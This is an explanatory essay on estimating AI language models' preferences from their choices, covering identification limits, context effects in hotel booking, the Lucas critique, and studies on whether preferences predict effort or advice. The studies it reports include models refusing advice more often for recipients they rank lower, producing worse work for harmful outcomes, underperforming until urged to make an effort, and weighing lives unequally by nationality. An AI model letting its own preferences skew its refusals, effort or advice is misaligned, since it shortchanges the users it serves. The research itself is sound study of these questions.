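When the data cannot distinguish between assumptions, researchers can report every weight that fits the data under at least one of them, instead of averaging over them. Economists call this partial identification. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) defines the identified set as all the values of a utility parameter that could have produced the observed actions under some prior beliefs and some information.

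In the diagnosis example, the cost ratio is (1 − q)/q, where q is the probability the AI acts on when it reports 0.2 and switches to "ill". If the researchers allow q to range from 0.2 to 0.4, the cost ratio can range from 1.5 to 4. The diagnoses alone don't favor any value in this interval. Without limits on q, the ratio could be any positive number, so the interval is only as reliable as those limits. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes this link as a duality, in which identifying an agent's beliefs also identifies its relative utilities, and vice versa.

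The interval must also allow for sampling error. Suppose the data place the reported switching point between 0.18 and 0.22, and the AI may act on anything from the reported probability to twice that. Then q lies between 0.18 and 0.44, and the ratio between 1.3 and 4.6. More diagnoses would narrow this range towards 1.5 to 4, but no further.

Throughout the range from 1.5 to 4, the AI gives missed cases more weight than false alarms, but it gives them at least twice as much only if q is at most 1/3. Researchers can also calculate how large an error would overturn a conclusion. For the two mistakes to have equal weight, the AI would have to act on a probability of 0.5 when it reports 0.2. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) uses a similar idea to test rationality, measuring how far beliefs, prices or utilities must change before a person's choices fit expected utility.

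Sensitivity analysis repeats the estimation under different assumptions to see how far the weights move. Yamin and colleagues' checks on reported probabilities are an example. If researchers change only one assumption at a time, they can miss errors that reinforce each other. Suppose the AI with inferred costs of 1 and 4 acts on twice the probability it reports, and its default also favours "ill". Its true cost ratio would then be 1 if its default were to answer "ill" 56 per cent of the time. For the AI with inferred costs of 10 and 40, which switches more sharply, the default would have to be 92 per cent.

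## What an inferred weight can be taken to mean

In the hotel study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices implied that it would pay 849 Hong Kong dollars a night for access to the hotel's club. Someone who repeats this figure may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the figure summarises how Gemini chose among the rooms in the test. A stronger claim is that it predicts how Gemini would choose in other settings, such as when it books for a particular traveller. The strongest is that something inside Gemini values club access at about this amount and causes its choices. A misspecified choice model undermines each claim in a different way, and each claim needs its own evidence.

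### Summarising the choices in a test

A misspecified model can still give an accurate summary, as it did for the two laboratories that valued a patient at 25.6 dollars and at 26 cents. Those values differed only because the laboratories asked different questions, so a weight from such a model means little unless researchers report the questions with it.

Inferred weights summarise a system's choices better the more closely the fitted model reproduces those choices. Reusens and colleagues scored this from 0, where the features of the rooms explain nothing, to 1, where they explain every choice. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.80 and Gemini 0.92, so Llama's weights are the loosest summary of the three. The fitted model typically assigned a probability of at least 77 per cent to the room that Llama chose and about 95 per cent to the room that Gemini chose.

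A close fit does not show which weights reflect values. The hotel model also included a constant for the room's position on the menu. Converted into money like the other weights, first place was worth about 960 dollars a night for Llama and about 100 for Gemini. Llama's figure summarizes its choices as legitimately as the one for club access does, but few people would conclude that it reflects a value Llama places on users staying in the first room listed.

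### Predicting choices in other settings

A misspecified model can keep predicting well as long as what it gets wrong stays the same. The false cost ratio of 4 predicts the choices of the diagnostic AI that acts on twice the probability it reports, but only until the prompt states the probability of illness. Good predictions on new questions of the same kind are therefore little evidence that a weight will transfer, so researchers have to test it in a different setting.

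Reusens and colleagues did this by telling the language models about the user, as a real booking service might. The table shows the estimated value of club access in Hong Kong dollars a night. The human figures come from the earlier survey of hotel guests.

| | No information about the user | Student on a tight budget | Same student, with three cheap past bookings | Business traveller whose company pays |
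|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,874 | −190 | 181 | 9,746 |
| GPT-4o | 1,349 | 160 | 243 | 12,730 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 849 | no estimate | no estimate | 92,562 |
| Human guests | 437 | 411 (leisure) | | 513 (business) |

Past bookings alone also had a large effect. After three examples in which the user had taken the more expensive room, the value of club access was 6.4 times as high for Llama, 8.5 times for GPT-4o and 10 times for Gemini. Three examples in which the user had taken the cheaper room lowered it for all three models.

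Some of these numbers are not plausible as values. Llama and GPT-4o chose the cheaper room for the student in more than 95 per cent of the pairs, which left fewer than 12 of the 240 choices to determine all the other weights. Llama's figure of −190 was nevertheless statistically significant. When the business traveller also had three expensive past bookings, Gemini's fitted weight on price became positive, which would imply a preference for higher prices. Reusens and colleagues treat such results as a sign that the method has failed rather than as preferences.

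Other shifts are what a user would want, since a student and an executive on expenses need different rooms. Shifts caused by how a room is described are harder to defend. When the researchers removed the statement that club access includes breakfast and evening cocktails, its estimated value fell by almost half for all three language models. When they added a passage about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view, the view's estimated value almost doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two. Part of this may be a reasonable response to new information, but a hotel could exploit it by writing longer descriptions.

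The estimates also changed when the information stayed the same. When the researchers swapped the two rooms in each pair, GPT-4o's estimated value for the view rose from 116 to 365 dollars, while Gemini's fell from 264 to 241. Paraphrasing the prompt affected Gemini least and Llama most, and some of Llama's values became negative. Quoting prices in US dollars or raising the temperature to 0.7 made less difference overall.

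### The Lucas critique

Economists call a parameter structural if it stays fixed when the setting changes. They want such parameters because they often have to predict the effects of untried policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the large forecasting models of the time did not contain structural parameters. Their equations described how households and firms behaved, but that behaviour depends on people's expectations, which a new policy changes.

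Lucas's best-known example concerns inflation. Suppose firms produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected:

output − normal output = b × (inflation − expected inflation)

If firms have expected 2 per cent inflation for many years, economists who ignore expectations will find that output rises by b for each extra percentage point of inflation. The relationship looks stable, and adding past inflation rates to the equation does not improve the fit. If the government then raises inflation permanently to 5 per cent, firms come to expect 5 per cent and the extra output disappears. Lucas concluded that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that it can predict the effects of a new policy.

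Lucas proposed writing the parameters of behaviour as θ(λ), where λ describes economic policy, and estimating how θ changes with λ. For a language model, λ would be the context and θ the fitted weights. Suppose a travel assistant values club access at 30 per cent of the nightly budget it thinks the user has. It would pay 840 dollars for a guest with a budget of 2,800, and 180 dollars for a guest with a budget of 600. Only the 30 per cent is structural, and researchers could find it by varying the stated budget.

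Economists disagree about whether anything stays fixed in this way. Lucas's followers built models on "deep parameters" such as tastes and technology, which they expected to stay the same when policy changed. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) calls it mind-boggling that they consider these models immune to Lucas's objection. There is even more reason to doubt that tastes stay fixed in language models, because a prompt can assign a model different ones.

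Lucas also thought that outsiders can predict people's responses only when both sides share the same view of what will happen. Researchers testing an AI often lack this shared view. They may not know whether it takes a question as a real decision, a piece of news or an exam.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If an AI values an outcome, one might expect it to work harder when its work could bring about that outcome. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues with four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various countries, saving animals, and enacting political policies. They fitted a separate Thurstonian model for each combination of language model and kind of outcome.

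The 28 fits predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from fitting, and the worst predicted 88.9 per cent. Fitted utility also rose almost perfectly with the number of people or animals saved.

The researchers then had the language models write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. For each comparison, a language model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two texts without knowing which outcome each was written for.

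The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that did not end in a tie (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of language model and task showed a reliable advantage. Larger gaps in utility did not produce one, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays. The models wrote no better when the stated outcome was saving 1,000 people than when the competition had no stated outcome.

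To show that the test could detect a difference in quality, Zhou and Ackerman varied other parts of the prompt.

| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urgent request for effort against no such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

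Asking for effort made a reliable difference in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the language models had not already been doing their best. It added 17 words to essays on average, while a preferred outcome added 0.3. The result for harmful outcomes shows that the promised consequence can affect quality, although the cause may be a trained reluctance to help with harm.

Preferred outcomes could still have a small effect, because the judges reached a verdict in fewer than half of the 8,400 comparisons and the confidence interval extends to 53.6 per cent. The fitted utilities also do not imply how large the effect should have been. Suppose extra effort raises an AI's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and lowers its utility by k. The AI will make the effort for an outcome worth U if 0.1 × U is greater than k, but k cannot be inferred from choices between outcomes. An AI might rank the outcomes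 sincerely and still find none of them worth the effort. It might also doubt that the sponsor exists, or do every task equally well whoever benefits.

The system could have real preferences under any of these explanations, but none of them justifies assuming that the fitted utilities predict effort. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of incentives, and that preferences that look misaligned are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. Their experiments support the first conclusion better than the second, because a bad preference could do harm through the system's advice or decisions even if it didn't affect how well the system writes an essay.

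### Where preferences do carry over

The best evidence that inferred preferences transfer to other behavior concerns advice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five frontier language models compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models which of two recipients a user should give money to. The two resulting rankings had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the models were asked to divide $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the amounts correlated with the preferences at 0.80 to 0.91. All five models refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked lower.

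The correlations for advice are so high partly because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are similar questions. Slama and colleagues also told the language models that the decision was subjective, which may have led them to use their own tastes. Task performance was a harder test. When correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a recipient, two language models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no reliable difference. For the language model with the strongest effect, accuracy ranged only from 88.9 to 89.5 per cent. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but ran too few to detect a small one.

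Betley and colleagues found more signs of influence when they asked language models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 tended to pick the activity it had rated more highly in another conversation, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's rating and how often it was picked. The correlation fell to 0.14 when GPT-5.5 could use a coin-flipping tool. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias at the highest reasoning setting.

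In an exploratory experiment, the same group told language models to send a small sum in bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always failed. The models tended to try more times before giving up when they said they liked donations to that recipient more. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This looks like the link between preference and effort that Zhou and Ackerman failed to find, but Betley and colleagues used ratings instead of utilities fitted to choices, and counted attempts instead of judging quality. A language model might also give up sooner because a transfer seems improper, and rate the recipient lower for the same reason.

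A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, cited another paper in which language models' reported motivation for tasks matched their choices. The reply was that a model's liking for a task may be a prediction that it will do the task well. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome. The bitcoin experiment also avoids it, because sending money is equally easy whoever receives it.

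These studies suggest that preferences carry over most reliably to behaviour that resembles the original choice. Even then, the weights may not carry over, since Abels and colleagues found that weights from questionnaires transferred poorly to games.

### Causes inside the system

A weight can predict choices in many settings without describing anything inside the AI. To claim that a weight describes something internal, researchers need to examine the AI's internal activity or intervene on it. Misspecification is most serious for this kind of claim, because different mechanisms can produce the same choices, and a wrong model may divide the causes of a choice into parts that the AI does not have.

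The best-known evidence of this kind comes from Mazeika and colleagues, whose probes predicted a large language model's choices from its activations. A sceptic can reply that they trained the probes on the fitted utilities, so the probes will have learned the errors in those utilities too.

This could happen with the hospital scheduler. It gives an hour of patients' waiting and an hour of nurses' overtime equal weight, but averaging over its position bias produced weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose its activations record the hours of waiting, h₁, and the hours of overtime, h₂, in separate directions. A linear probe can then calculate any weighted sum of the two. If the researchers train a probe on the fitted utility, −(0.2h₁ + 0.8h₂), it will reproduce that utility perfectly, but a probe trained on the true utility, −(h₁ + h₂), would do equally well. The probe's accuracy therefore shows that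 the scheduler keeps track of the hours, but not how it weights them.

The objection is weaker when the errors in the fitted utilities are random. If sampling noise makes the fitted utility of a kayak slightly too high, a probe trained on other outcomes can't learn that error, and its estimate for the kayak might be closer to the truth than the fitted utility. But a probe can learn any error that follows a pattern in the features of the outcomes, as position bias does for the scheduler.

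A useful control is to train the same kind of probe on invented weights or on another language model's utilities. If this probe is just as accurate, the original may have found only a general description of the outcomes. Researchers can also change the activations along the original probe's direction and see whether the choices change. A change would be evidence that the direction affects the choices, but not that the inferred weights are right. The scheduler's choices would change even if the weights were wrong, because making a schedule appear to have more waiting and more overtime lowers its appeal whatever the ratio between the two weights.

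Changing one feature at a time would be more informative. If the researchers alter the scheduler's activations so that one schedule appears to have an extra hour of waiting, the log odds of choosing that schedule should fall by 1. An apparent extra hour of overtime should have the same effect. The position bias is the same before and after each change, so it doesn't affect the size of the fall, and the equal falls show that the weights are equal. This test still assumes that the researchers have correctly identified what represents an hour of waiting, and that changing it affects nothing else.

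Prompts are a cruder way to intervene. Yamin and colleagues got mixed results from stating costs and probabilities in the prompt, and these results only partly support the idea that beliefs and weights are separate parts of these systems.

### What counts as a preference

The amount of this evidence a researcher needs depends on what a preference is. Economists and philosophers have defined preferences differently, and their definitions lead to different conclusions about GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives. Its rate fell from 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life to 1.7 when each option also stated who would die. Mazeika reported that such rates move closer to 1 when language models reason before choosing.

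Many economists treat preference as nothing more than consistent choice. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on observable choices, without assuming anything about utility as a feeling. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a similar approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). On this view, GPT-4o's answers to the original question reveal a preference if they are consistent, and no discovery about its activations could show otherwise. The second wording creates a difficulty because the choices do not show whether the two wordings offer the same options. If they do, GPT-4o has no consistent exchange rate. If they offer different options, as Mazeika argued, it has two exchange rates and may be consistent.

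The philosopher Daniel Hausman rejects this approach in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). He defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, a mental ranking of alternatives that takes account of everything the agent considers relevant. Choices reveal such rankings only in combination with beliefs. Romeo kills himself because he believes Juliet is dead, not because he prefers death to a life with her. By Hausman's standard, GPT-4o's original answers are doubtful evidence of a preference for Japanese lives, because a total evaluation should not change so much when the question spells out the consequences or the model has time to reason. The change is not conclusive, since reasoning may also lead a language model to give a more acceptable answer. It also has not been shown that GPT-4o makes total comparative evaluations at all.

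Some of Hausman's critics think this asks for more psychology than researchers need. Johanna Thoma (*In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory*, 2021) accepts that researchers must know how an agent sees its options, but argues that preference can still be defined in terms of choice. Romeo sees his options as death and a life without Juliet, and his choice reveals which of these he prefers. Researchers would similarly have to find out whether GPT-4o thinks it is comparing pieces of news or deciding who lives, but its choices would then be enough to reveal its preferences.

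Francesco Guala argues in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019) that preferences are dispositions to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs, and that many different mechanisms can produce the same disposition. On this view, a language model could have preferences without anything like a human mind. But for its exchange rate to count as a preference, GPT-4o would have to show the same rate whenever its beliefs about the options were the same, including under paraphrases and in other tasks.

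*Do LLMs Have Desires?* sets a different standard, under which an agent shows that it values A over B by working harder to achieve A. The seven language models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiments did not meet it. The standard may be too strict as a test of preference, since a conscientious translator can prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to avoid the question of what goes on in the mind. They describe each choice by the options available and by its ancillary conditions, such as the order of the options, which may affect the choice but should not affect a judgement about what is better for the person. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any of these conditions. Language models answer with some randomness, so researchers would have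 to relax this rule, for instance by requiring that the model choose x over y more than half the time under every condition.

If the two wordings of the question to GPT-4o count as ancillary conditions, its fitted exchange rates support only a partial ranking. Saving one Japanese person ranks above saving one American, and saving seven Americans ranks above saving one Japanese person. For two to six Americans, the preference depends on the wording, so there is no ranking. If the rate fell below 1 when GPT-4o reasoned first, the preference for one Japanese person over one American would also disappear. Bernheim and Rangel also allow researchers to discard choices when separate evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options. Someone convinced that GPT-4o mistook the original question for news could discard those answers and keep the rate of 1.7.

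The result depends heavily on which conditions count as ancillary. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that every language model tested was more likely to choose a premium option when the prompt associated the purchase with pleasure rather than practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the rate of premium choices by 248 per cent, which would take a rate of 20 per cent to 70 per cent. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account raised it by 36 per cent, enough to take 45 per cent to 61 per cent. Either change could reverse the majority choice and so leave the two options unranked. But a user who mentions a special treat has given the assistant a good reason to choose the premium option, so that condition should not count as ancillary. The gift card is a better candidate, at least if the user could spend it as freely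 as the money in the account.
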